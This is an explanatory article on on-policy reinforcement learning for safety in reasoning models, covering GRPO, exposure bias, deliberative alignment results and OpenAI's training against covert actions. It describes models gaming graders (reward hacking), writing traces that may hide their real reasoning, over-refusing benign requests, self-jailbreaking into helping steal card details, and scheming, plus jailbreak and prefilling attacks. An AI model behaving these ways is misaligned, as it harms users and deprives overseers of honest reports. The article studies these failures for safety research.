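# On-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Safety in Reasoning Models: What It Fixes and What It Costs

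## What is on-policy reinforcement learning for safety?

On-policy reinforcement learning for safety trains a language model to respond well to dangerous requests. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, an automatic grader scores each one, and training makes high-scoring text more likely and low-scoring text less likely. The policy is what reinforcement learning trains. In a language model, it is the probability distribution from which the model draws each next token (a word or piece of a word). Training is on-policy when the text comes from the current version of the model, and off-policy when it comes from elsewhere, such as a fixed file of examples. OpenAI uses a form of the method, called deliberative alignment, to train its models to reason about the company's safety policies before they respond, and several research groups have published open recipes.

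### Trace and answer

Most of this work concerns reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought, also called a reasoning trace or simply a trace, before they give a final answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that learn through reinforcement learning to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes before responding to the user. Open models usually put the trace between an opening and a closing marker, and everything after the closing marker is the answer.

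*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example from the training data for its recipe, TARS. The prompt is a question about how to learn to steal people's wallets. The trace starts by restating the question, as someone thinking aloud would, and the answer is an apology and a refusal.

*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process in symbols. Given a prompt x, the model samples a trace z token by token, then an answer y that depends on both x and z, so the trace affects the answer even if nobody reads it. The paper calls a trace unsafe once it has reached a point from which a harmful answer is highly likely, whether or not the model has finished writing.

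The habit of writing traces comes largely from reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned only from rule-based rewards for a correct result and the proper format. The full R1 first imitated curated long traces and then went through reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, explains that in this style of training the reward depends only on the final outcome, and the model may write anything before reaching it. Safety training has borrowed much of this design.

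A trace may omit part of a model's reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI built part of Astra with a technique called recurrent depth, which leaves some reasoning steps unexpressed. A grader that reads such a model's traces can assess only part of the reasoning that led to the answer.

### What counts as a good response

Safety training aims to make a model respond safely to harmful prompts without refusing benign ones, and these two aims conflict. Zhang and colleagues classify prompts as harmful or benign and responses as safe or unsafe, and they count refusals as safe. Any safe response to a harmful prompt is acceptable, but a response to a benign prompt must be safe without being a refusal. A model that refused everything would therefore meet the standard on every harmful prompt and fail it on every benign one.

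A safe response to a worrying prompt can also redirect the request instead of refusing it. Another prompt in the TARS data asks for the best way to beat up someone bigger and stronger, and the example answer discusses how to face a potential conflict with such a person.

Over-refusal means refusing a request that the model should answer, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Two common sets of test prompts, XSTest and OR-Bench, measure it with requests that look harmful but are not. For OR-Bench, language models generated harmful prompts, rewrote them into harmless ones that still sound toxic, and kept those that models would probably refuse. Refusal calibration is a broader term for how well a model's refusals match the requests it should refuse.

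A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt designed to get around a model's refusal training, perhaps by wrapping a harmful request in a story. Prefilling goes further. Someone starts the model's trace with text the model did not write, such as the opening of a plan to comply, and the model then continues from there. Researchers use prefilling to test and train models. They hope the model will recover, meaning that it returns to a safe answer after the trace has become unsafe.

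Safety training can reduce a model's reasoning ability, for example in mathematics. This loss is called the safety tax.

### Imitation, preference pairs and fresh rollouts

Developers have three main ways to train for these aims. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) provides a framework for comparing them, which describes any training method by where the text comes from, what scores it, and how the score becomes a weight on each token.

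In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good traces and answers, often written by a stronger model, and train the model to imitate those examples by making each token more probable. Every token has a weight of 1, and SFT cannot mark a response as bad. The model also never trains on its own text, which leads to exposure bias, a mismatch between the text it trained on and the text it must continue in use.

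Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The model therefore learns from negative examples as well as positive ones. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* describes, both responses come from the model as it was just after SFT, so at first they resemble what the model would write. The pairs stay the same as the model changes during training, so they become less like its current responses.

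Reinforcement learning on fresh rollouts avoids that staleness. A rollout is one complete trace and answer that developers sample from the policy during training, and they keep sampling new ones as the policy changes. They need prompts and a grader, but no example responses. The drawback is that the model has to generate a great deal of text, most of it only to be scored.

Developers often combine imitation and reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues begin TARS with light SFT on 1,000 harmful prompts, each with up to four traces and answers from DeepSeek-R1, for about 3,600 examples in total. The examples are meant to teach the format and some useful ways of reasoning about a request, and they need not be perfectly safe. The team stops this training early to keep the model's outputs varied, because the next stage learns by comparing rollouts with one another.

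### One training step

The usual algorithm for that stage is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second large network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead uses the average reward of several rollouts for the same prompt. Several safety recipes use a variant of GRPO described in *DAPO* (2025).

Each training step begins with the current model sampling a group of rollouts for each prompt. The group size is 8 in TARS, 16 in the *DAPO* experiments, and 64 in *DeepSeekMath*. The rollouts differ because the model draws tokens at random from its distribution.

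Next comes grading, and here safety is harder than mathematics. *DAPO* scores a mathematics rollout with a rule, +1 if the final answer matches the known one and −1 if it does not, and so sidesteps the weaknesses of learned reward models. A harmful request has no answer key, and many different responses to it are acceptable. Safety recipes therefore rely on another model as the safety grader, of which there are a few kinds:

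- A guard or moderation classifier rates text for categories of harm. TARS uses one for harmful prompts. If the highest category score is below 0.1 the reward is 1, and otherwise it is one minus that score, so an answer that scores 0.3 for violence earns 0.7.
- A learned reward model gives a general score for quality. TARS uses one for harmless prompts, where the answer should be helpful, and squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1.
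- A prompted judge is a general language model with instructions on what to look for. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a judge of this sort in its recipe, SARA, and has it assess the trace as well as the answer. Both TARS graders read only the answer.

Any of these can be wrong, and training reinforces whatever the grader scores highly, even when the score is mistaken. Grader exploitation, also called reward hacking, occurs when a model's score rises but the model doesn't show the behaviour that the grader's designers wanted to measure.

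Then GRPO compares the rollouts in the group. For rollout i with reward r_i, it computes an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

The mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in that group. For example, if a harmful prompt has 8 rollouts, of which 7 are safe (reward 1) and 1 is unsafe (reward 0), the mean is 7/8, or 0.875, and the standard deviation is √(7 × 1)/8, or about 0.33. Each safe rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.875)/0.33, about +0.38, and the unsafe one gets (0 − 0.875)/0.33, about −2.65. The advantages in a group always add up to zero.

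Finally, the update adjusts the model's parameters to make tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. Two mechanisms keep the change small. The first, clipping, removes the incentive to push a token's probability past a set ratio of its previous value. At the common setting of 0.2, there is no incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 to above 0.012 before the model samples again. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 0.28 to give rare tokens more room. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference copy of the model. TARS keeps a small penalty, while *DAPO* drops it on the grounds that training long traces takes a model far from its starting point anyway.

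The model then writes new rollouts and the cycle repeats. The term "on-policy" is slightly loose here. *DeepSeekMath* makes one update per round of sampling, but the *DAPO* experiments make 16, so by the last update the rollouts come from a slightly older policy. The formula adjusts for the difference using the ratio of new to old probabilities.

### When a group teaches nothing

GRPO calculates each rollout's advantage only relative to the other rollouts for the same prompt. If all 8 rollouts are safe, or all 8 are unsafe, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

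Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work this out exactly for rewards of 0 or 1. The update for a prompt points from the average unsafe rollout towards the average safe one, and its length is scaled by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That standard deviation is 0.5 for an evenly split group and 0.33 for the 7-to-1 group above. Other things being equal, the 7-to-1 prompt therefore produces a smaller update than an evenly split one, even though its lone unsafe rollout carries a heavy weight.

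They also calculate the chance that all rollouts in a group get the same grade, which is p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability of a good rollout and G is the group size. If a model already handles a harmful prompt safely 95% of the time, about two in three groups of 8 will be unanimous. The training signal therefore weakens as the model improves, just when the remaining failures are rare and worth finding. Larger groups help but require more computation. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with p = 0.5 needs 11 rollouts to provide 95% of the signal that a very large group would give, while a prompt with p = 0.95 needs 69.

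*DAPO* discards unanimous groups and samples more prompts until the batch contains only mixed groups. Another remedy is to look for prompts on which the model still sometimes fails. To do this, Kim and colleagues attack their own model after its SFT stage and add the attacks to the training prompts.

### One reward for the whole trace

GRPO computes one advantage, A_i, for each rollout i and applies it to every token in that rollout, from the first word of the trace to the last word of the answer. The update therefore doesn't identify which tokens made a rollout good. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that the advantage is the same for every token because only the finished output is rewarded. Since the whole reward arrives at the end, the reward still to come is the same at every position, and GRPO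 subtracts the same group average from it each time.

Training therefore changes the trace even when the grader reads only the answer, and the signal doesn't identify which part of a trace was at fault. Suppose the unsafe rollout in the example starts by correctly identifying the danger, then decides that the user is probably a novelist and gives instructions. The correct opening gets −2.65 per token, the same as the bad decision. If one of the safe rollouts works out the harmful steps in its trace and then refuses in its answer, those steps get the same +0.38 per token as the refusal.

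Averaging over many groups partly corrects this. The update depends on the contrast between safe and unsafe rollouts, so text that appears equally often in both tends to cancel out. If harmful planning in a trace usually leads to a harmful answer, grading only the answer will make both less likely. This effect on planning weakens if the model often plans the harm and then refuses, and it disappears if planning makes no difference to the answer.

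Credit can in principle be assigned more finely. *DeepSeekMath* also describes process supervision, in which a reward model scores each step of the reasoning and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) surveys later methods that concentrate the update on the tokens or steps most likely to matter. Grading the trace does not by itself make credit finer, since SARA's judge assesses both trace and answer but combines the assessments into a single number for the rollout. Self-ReSET uses a guard model to label a trace token by token, but only to find where the trace first turned unsafe so that training can restart there, and the reward is still a single 0 or 1 for the answer.

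## Why train on the model's own reasoning instead of safe examples?

Imitating safe examples is simpler than reinforcement learning, and developers can reuse the same examples for many models. The main argument against relying on them is exposure bias. The model never trains on its own text, so if it makes a mistake partway through a trace, it has to continue from a passage unlike the sound reasoning in its examples, none of which show what to do next. Long traces make this worse because errors have more chances to occur and more later steps to affect.

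Zhang and colleagues argue that adding examples of mistakes and corrections helps only partly. A fixed set can't cover every possible mistake, and the mistakes a model makes change during training.

### How errors compound

The argument comes from imitation learning, the study of how to train a program by having it copy an expert. A program that copies a careful driver mostly sees the road from the middle of the lane. Once it drifts towards the edge it faces views that the driver never produced, steers badly there and drifts further. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that because of such compounding, the performance guarantee for a copying program worsens with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as:

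J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J(π) is the learner's expected total cost over T steps, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and J(π*) is the expert's. The error rate ε is the probability that the learner acts differently from the expert in a situation the expert would encounter. The chance of at least one departure in T steps is at most Tε. After a departure, every remaining step can have the maximum cost of 1, which adds at most T. Multiplying these two bounds gives T²ε. For a language model, a step is one token and the situation is all the text so far.

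Suppose a model departs from safe reasoning with probability 1 in 10,000 at each token. The chance of at least one departure in T tokens is 1 − 0.9999^T, which is about 0.5% for a 50-token reply, 18% for a 2,000-token trace and 63% for a 10,000-token trace.

The risk described so far grows no faster than the length, and the square comes from what happens after the first departure. Ross and Bagnell's bound is tight, meaning that some problems reach it. Ross and colleagues give a formula for one, a sequence prediction problem from Kääriäinen (2006). The formula fits a sequence in which each output depends on the one before, so a slip makes all later outputs wrong until a second slip cancels it. At the same error rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of wrong outputs is about 0.13 in a sequence of 50 and 176 in a sequence of 2,000, which is nearly 1,400 times as many errors in a sequence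 40 times as long. If each slip affected only its own token, the longer sequence would average 0.2 wrong outputs.

### Corrections in the learner's own states

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It starts with ordinary imitation of an expert's demonstrations. The resulting policy then performs the task itself, mistakes included, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. Those labels join the dataset, the learner trains again on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. The bound for a policy that does well in the situations it reaches itself is:

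J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here ε is the learner's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is, and the cost grows only linearly with T. If a wrong action can leave even the expert unable to recover, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over plain imitation disappears.

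Reasoning traces look like a favourable case, because a trace that has begun to plan a harmful answer can still end in a refusal. As long as the user sees only the answer, turning back late does little harm. But u describes what an expert could do from that point, and we need experiments to find out whether a model does the same.

### Swapping the start of a trace

*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, which the team ran before designing RECAP, their recipe for training models to recover from bad openings. They tested six models on the 313 harmful prompts in the StrongREJECT benchmark, and GPT-4o judged whether each final answer was safe. Five of the models had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and the sixth, Qwen3-4B, came from a different family. The team made each model continue from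 the first 200 words of a reasoning trace by either the least safe or the safest of the five DeepSeek-derived models. The table gives the percentage of safe answers.

| Model | No inserted opening | Opening from the 1.5B model | Opening from the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-derived Qwen 1.5B | 14.0 | 13.3 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-derived Qwen 7B | 35.9 | 20.8 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-derived Llama 8B | 57.8 | 45.1 | 71.2 |
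| DeepSeek-derived Qwen 14B | 67.8 | 47.6 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-derived Qwen 32B | 72.2 | 35.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2 | 76.7 | 84.4 |

Openings from the 1.5B model lowered the scores of the four larger DeepSeek-derived models by 13 to 37 points, and the safest of them dropped the most. Inserting text doesn't explain this, since the 1.5B and 32B models' scores barely changed when they continued from their own openings.

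The gains from safer openings vary more between models. Peng and colleagues report an average improvement of 91.7%, but that is a mean of relative gains, inflated by the 1.5B model's rise from 14 to 51. The four smaller DeepSeek-derived models gained about 20 percentage points on average, and the 14B model gained less than 2.

Qwen3-4B became less safe with both openings. This may be because both came from less safe models, since Qwen3-4B was already safer than the 32B model. Unfamiliar text may also have contributed, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations for this model.

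Continuing from another model's openings also changed performance outside safety. On 500 mathematics problems, the 32B model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 82.8% when it continued from the 1.5B model's openings. Qwen3-4B's helpfulness score on the harmless prompts of XSTest rose from 84.0 to 93.2 when it continued from the 32B model's openings.

These results support one part of the exposure bias argument, that models often fail to correct a bad start. They provide little evidence about the other part, how often a model produces a bad start by itself, because the researchers chose and inserted the openings.

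### Self-jailbreaking

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied models that developers had trained further on harmless material, such as mathematics and code, to make them better at reasoning. On StrongREJECT, the original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the prompts. After the reasoning training, the rate was between 60% and 95%, even though nobody had tried to jailbreak the models.

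In many of these failures, the model justified complying in its own reasoning trace. When asked for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing defences, and then helped. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. It accounted for roughly 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model.

The models could still identify harm. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in its trace, and when asked directly to classify the prompts, the models were right 95% to 99% of the time. They also had not copied their excuses from the training data. The public training data for one of them, s1.1, contained none of the common phrases, such as "maybe the user".

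Yong and Bach also tested whether a single sentence in a trace can move the model toward compliance. They stopped s1.1 after a self-jailbreaking sentence, had it rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone, and compared the model's internal activations in the two versions. The original sentences raised a measure of compliance by 3.1 on average and lowered a measure of perceived harm by 2.9. The rewritten ones changed both by 0.2 or less. The compounding argument depends on this kind of error, in which one bad step makes the next more likely.

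Two other findings weaken the simple case for on-policy training. First, some of the affected models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, so training on a model's own samples gives no protection if the reward doesn't cover safety. Second, a small amount of imitation training was enough to restore refusals. After retraining with 50 extra examples from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety traces from a larger teacher model, s1.1 refused over 95% of harmful requests on the safety benchmarks. About 37% of its safe outputs still contained self-jailbreaking in the trace, so the examples had changed the outcome more than the reasoning.

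### Does imitation have to compound errors?

The T²ε bound describes the worst case, and a newer analysis suggests that the way language models imitate can avoid it. The older theory counts how often the learner picks the wrong action. SFT instead minimises the logarithmic loss, which depends on how much probability the model gives to each token in the example. Adding up that loss over a trace amounts to fitting the probability of the whole trace at once. Foster, Block and Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that, for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's shortfall in reward is with high probability at most:

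8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of example traces, R is the range of the total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the learner could choose among, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The trace length T doesn't appear. If safety is a single verdict on the final answer, R is 1 and a longer trace is no harder to imitate well. For experts that act partly at random, as language models do, the shortfall shrinks more slowly with n, but the guarantee still doesn't depend on length when the reward is a single verdict.

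The worked example above assumed that short and long traces have the same error rate per token. That assumption fails under this theorem because the bound applies to the whole trace, so the rate per token has to fall as traces get longer. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no method that queries the expert during training can do better in general. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse.

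The result requires the model to use the same parameters at every step, which transformers do, and to be able to represent the expert exactly. The second condition is doubtful in safety training, where a small model often imitates a much larger one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that when this condition fails, errors can again grow with length. Even if some setting of the model's parameters would come close to the expert, next-token training can settle on one whose error is larger by a factor proportional to the length, T.

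DAgger-style corrections don't avoid this problem. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that it can affect any objective that sums a loss over tokens, including those that query the expert during training. The theorem doesn't cover reinforcement learning on a reward for the whole rollout, since that method doesn't train the model to match a teacher's distribution. However, there is no corresponding guarantee that this method avoids the problem.

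Safety training may work less well when the teacher is a poor fit for the student. *Beyond SFT* (2025) proposes that STAR-1 works well on DeepSeek-derived models because DeepSeek-R1 wrote its traces. The results in *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) only partly fit this explanation. Training on STAR-1 lowered a combined rate of harmful answers and over-refusals by about 26 points on an 8B DeepSeek-derived model but by only 6 on a 7B one, less than the 10-point drop on a small Qwen3 model from outside the family.

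### What reinforcement learning leaves out

In on-policy reinforcement learning, as in DAgger, the learner trains on situations it reaches itself, but no expert supplies the right action in each one. The safety grader returns one score for the whole rollout, so the model has to find a safe continuation by chance before training can reinforce it. Suppose a model recovers from a certain bad passage 1% of the time. If developers sample 8 continuations from that passage, the chance that at least one recovers is about 8%. Otherwise, all 8 are unsafe and the group gives GRPO no training signal.

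Ordinary rollouts emphasize recovery even less. If the grader reads only the answer, a trace that goes wrong and recovers gets the same reward as one that never went wrong. The linear bound for DAgger is therefore a reason to expect on-policy training to help, but it doesn't guarantee that reinforcement learning will. On-policy distillation is closer to DAgger because a teacher model corrects the student's own text token by token.

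Another weakness of on-policy sampling is that it covers only the situations the model gets into on the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7B model with DAPO on harmless prompts and plainly worded harmful ones. It then answered safely 95.6% of the time on StrongREJECT, which is also plainly worded, but only 66.4% of the time on the adversarial prompts in another benchmark, Fortress. Peng and colleagues saw a similar gap when they inserted the 1.5B model's openings into traces. Their DAPO-trained 8B model dropped from 96.8% safe answers to 79.2%, and their 14B model from 99.0% to 80.5%. Both models still answered safely far more often than before training, but their training had not included such openings.

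Developers can expose a model to a wider range of errors by inserting bad openings into its reasoning during training, as RECAP does, but two teams' results conflict on whether errors from another model work well enough. When Zhang and colleagues applied RECAP to Qwen3-8B, it scored 80.2 on the WildJailbreak set of jailbreak prompts, slightly below plain DAPO at 82.8. They conclude that another model's errors differ too much from the ones a capable model makes. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on openings from an unrelated Llama model and scored 89.9 on the same benchmark, against 80.7 for plain DAPO. The teams used different models and training prompts, so the disagreement remains open, but the second result shows that training on another model's errors can help.

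A model can also be trained on its own reasoning without reinforcement learning. In ThinkSafe, the model writes safe traces once, with an instruction to refuse harmful prompts, and then learns to imitate those that pass a safety filter. Lee and colleagues used perplexity to measure how predictable such data is to the original model, where 1 would mean perfectly predictable. For Qwen3-1.7B, the model's own traces scored 1.55 and STAR-1's scored 7.35. Self-written data thus removes much of the mismatch in style and content at the start of training. However, the filter leaves few failures to learn from, and because the data stays fixed while the model changes, it matches the model's current behaviour less closely as training proceeds.

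## How does deliberative alignment work, and what did OpenAI report?

Deliberative alignment is a training method that OpenAI developed for its o-series of reasoning models, including o1 and o3-mini, and introduced in *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI first trains a model to imitate traces that the model wrote with the company's safety policies in its context, and then uses reinforcement learning on fresh responses.

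Deliberative alignment differs from most earlier safety training because it teaches the model the text of the policies. In most earlier methods, a model is trained only on examples of good and bad responses and has to infer the rules behind them. Even in Constitutional AI, where a model uses written principles to revise and rank responses, the trained model learns only from the revised responses and rankings. Deliberative alignment puts the relevant rules into the traces, so the model learns to recall them and apply them to new requests.

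The policies are too long to include in every prompt, although that would be simpler and o1 models often reason correctly about a risky request when they can read the rules. The detailed policy for a single category of harm is 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, and the policies for all categories together don't fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Reading pages of rules would also slow responses to harmless requests, which are most of what users send.

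### From written policies to training examples

OpenAI's safety specifications consist of content policies and style guidelines. Each content policy covers one category, such as self-harm, extremism or illicit behaviour, and sets out when the model should comply, refuse or give a "safe completion", which is a careful response to a sensitive request that shouldn't simply be refused. The style guidelines describe how each kind of response should look. For example, a refusal should contain only a brief apology and a brief statement that the model can't help.

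OpenAI uses each training prompt's category label to build a shorter specification for that prompt, with full detail on the prompt's own category and only summaries of the others. Guan and colleagues found that reasoning models were more likely to attend to the relevant rules when given this version rather than the complete document.

Suppose a user asks how to make a convincing disabled parking placard. The request falls under illicit behaviour, where the policy forbids instructions for non-violent wrongdoing but allows historical descriptions of it. OpenAI gives the request to a helpful-only reasoning model, which is trained without any safety data. The prompt also contains the specification for illicit behaviour and an instruction to cite the relevant parts. The model writes a trace that discusses the policy, then an answer.

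Next, OpenAI discards malformed responses and has a judge score the rest. The judge is another reasoning model, which gets the policies only through its prompt. It receives the request, the trace and the answer, then rates the answer for correctness, helpfulness and compliance, and the trace for quality. OpenAI runs the judge k times on each response and keeps the lowest score, because any single run may miss a problem.

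The paper doesn't give the value of k, but suppose it is four and the judge misses a certain flaw 40% of the time. If the runs are independent, the chance that all four miss the flaw is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. Taking the minimum score also makes more good responses fail. If each run wrongly marks down a good response 5% of the time, about 19% of good responses will get at least one bad score. That is acceptable when OpenAI can generate more responses. Taking the minimum doesn't help with a flaw that the judge always misses.

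Some prompts also come with a label for the ideal response, such as "refuse". The label may come from a person or another model and may be wrong, so the judge's prompt presents it as another AI's opinion and asks the judge to say whether it agrees and why.

OpenAI then uses SFT to train the helpful-only model on the high-scoring traces and answers, together with other data for general capabilities. It removes the specification from the prompt, leaving only the question about the placard. The trace the model has to imitate still discusses the policy, so the model must learn to produce the policy from memory. Guan and colleagues published a sample in which o1 does this with the placard question. In its trace, o1 identifies the request as forgery and notes that the policy requires a refusal, then answers with a one-sentence apology and refusal.

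People write the policies and supply some of the labels, but nobody writes the example responses by hand. As in ThinkSafe, the model imitates traces that it wrote itself, though these differ from what it would write without the policies in its prompt.

### Hiding the trace from the judge

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model responds to safety prompts without seeing the specification. The same judge scores each response, again using the specification for the prompt's category, and OpenAI adds this score to the model's other training rewards.

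During reinforcement learning, the judge no longer receives the trace. Guan and colleagues say they avoid "direct optimization pressure" on the trace to reduce the chance of encouraging deceptive ones. If the judge scored traces, training would favour whatever reasoning scored well, and a model might learn to write acceptable reasoning that had little to do with how it reached its answer. The filtering stage carries less of this risk because it selects from traces that the model wrote before any training against the judge. Reinforcement learning repeats the selection many times, so the model has many more chances to learn what the judge rewards.

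Hiding the trace from the grader removes only the direct pressure on it, because rewarding an answer still changes the trace that led to it. Researchers disagree about whether a safety grader should read traces. OpenAI compromises by using imitation to teach the model how to reason about policies, then rewarding only its answers.

OpenAI put all o-series models through the SFT stage but added the judge's reward to reinforcement learning only for o1 and o3-mini. An earlier release, o1-preview, therefore learned the policies without that reward.

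### Safety results for o1

The main comparison is with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without a reasoning trace. All the scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to StrongREJECT jailbreaks | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Safe responses to difficult requests from real use | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
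| Correct style for refusals | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Correct style for self-harm responses | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Correct style for medical, legal and similar advice | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The jailbreak test combined 60 forbidden requests with 35 jailbreak techniques, for 2,100 prompts. The score, called goodness@0.1, measures how safe a model is against the most effective 10% of techniques for each request, which is three or four of the 35. This is close to a worst-case measure, so a model that resists most techniques can still score badly.

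Some of the jailbreaks confused the automatic grader, so OpenAI also had a team of 35 people review the responses, with at least two reviewers for each. They scored o1 at 0.92 and GPT-4o at 0.35, close to the automatic results. They scored Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.90. The o1 result shows that a model trained with deliberative alignment can be very resistant to these jailbreaks, but Anthropic achieved nearly the same score without OpenAI's method.

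The gains in style are large partly because OpenAI rewrote its guidelines for safe completions after it released o1-preview. The test therefore measured GPT-4o and o1-preview against a standard they had never learned. GPT-4o's score of 0.04 on self-harm means that it rarely followed the new guidelines, not that 96% of its responses were dangerous.

Only o1 was trained with the judge's reward, but it differs from o1-preview in other ways too, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the reward's effect. Guan and colleagues suggest that the reward explains the improvement in refusal style, from 0.69 to 0.79. Jailbreak resistance also rose, from 0.66 to 0.88, but the score on difficult requests from real use fell slightly.

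Another experiment varied how much computation o1 could spend on its trace. With more computation, o1 resisted jailbreaks better and followed the complicated guidelines for medical and legal advice more closely, while its scores on the easier tests barely changed. This suggests that the reasoning helps o1 produce safe answers in hard cases, but it doesn't show that it helps because the model recalls the policies.

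### Policy recall and transfer

Guan and colleagues studied the method more closely using a version of o1-mini, a smaller model, with a reduced training setup. They first checked whether its traces referred to the right policy. They extracted every sentence containing a word such as "policy" or "allowed", had another model identify which category the sentence drew on, and compared that with the prompt's category.

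When a prompt called for a refusal, the trace referred to the right policy category 75% of the time, compared with 27% for a version without safety training. When a prompt called for a safe completion, the figures were 91% and 21%. The version without safety training scored above zero partly because its pretraining data included some material about safety, and partly because the check counts loose references. For example, a trace that says only that illegal content is not allowed counts as a reference to the policy on illicit behaviour. The measure covers only what the trace mentions, so a model could cite the right policy and still decide on other grounds.

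The team also tested whether the training carries over to unfamiliar kinds of prompts. They trained one version of the model on all the safety data and another on only the unencoded English portion. The rest of the training data for both versions included other languages and encodings, so both could read such prompts.

To test encoded requests, the team disguised 250 forbidden requests with several encodings, such as base64, which turns text into letters and digits. The model without safety training refused every encoded version of 65% of the requests, compared with 97% for the model trained on the restricted safety data and 95% for the model trained on all the data. The three models refused 44%, 69% and 68%, respectively, of jailbreaks translated into other languages.

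The restricted data therefore worked as well as the full set, which is good evidence that the model had learned more than a list of familiar attacks. But both trained versions still failed to refuse nearly a third of the translated jailbreaks. Because the experiment removed data from the whole pipeline, it can't show whether the transfer came from imitation or from reinforcement learning.

### What each stage contributes

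The best evidence on that question is an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each one does. Guan and colleagues trained four versions of the reduced o1-mini, with safety data in both stages, only in SFT, only in reinforcement learning, or in neither. All four versions kept the training data for general capabilities.

The version with safety data in both stages did much better than the one with none at avoiding disallowed content, following the style guidelines and resisting jailbreaks, but it also refused more harmless requests. Versions with safety data in only one stage had results in between. Guan and colleagues conclude that SFT gives the model a strong initial tendency towards safe reasoning and that reinforcement learning then teaches it to use its trace more effectively.

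OpenAI also tried giving the untrained version a summary of all the policies at inference time. It was less safe than the fully trained version and often less safe than the version with safety data only in SFT. It had particular trouble with the style guidelines.

The ablation shows that the on-policy stage added something that imitating this set of examples did not. It also shows that a model can learn some safe behaviour through reinforcement learning without any example responses. This model refused some harmful requests even without safety training, so there were some safe responses to reinforce from the start.

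The experiment can't show why the on-policy stage helped. The version with both stages received more total safety training than either single-stage version, and OpenAI has not disclosed which reinforcement learning algorithm it used or how many prompts and how much compute each stage took. Using the same compute for more SFT instead of reinforcement learning might have closed some or all of the gap.

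Another possible explanation is that the version with safety data only in SFT lost some of its safety training afterwards, when it went through reinforcement learning for general capabilities. Yong and Bach found that further training on harmless reasoning tasks can undo a model's refusals. Safety rewards may therefore have helped partly by preserving what the model had learned from SFT, and a developer might get the same benefit by doing SFT last.

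The ablation also doesn't properly test the argument about exposure bias. The SFT examples came from the same model that was trained on them, so the ablation didn't compare reinforcement learning with imitating a different model. A direct test would use the same prompts, judge and amount of computation for both methods, and would change only whether the model keeps writing new responses as it learns. No version had a judge that read the trace during reinforcement learning, so OpenAI's decision to hide the trace from the judge is supported by an argument, not by this experiment.

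### Training against covert actions

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, applied the method with a new specification. It covered the model's own conduct during a task, whereas the o1 policies mostly concern what users ask for. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes the target as covert actions, where a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The researchers used these as a measurable stand-in for scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others.

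The specification is much shorter than OpenAI's content policies. It forbids covert actions and strategic deception. The model must treat uncertain cases as violations, and if it can't follow the rules, it must refuse and alert someone. OpenAI trained versions of its o3 and o4-mini models to read and reason about these principles before acting.

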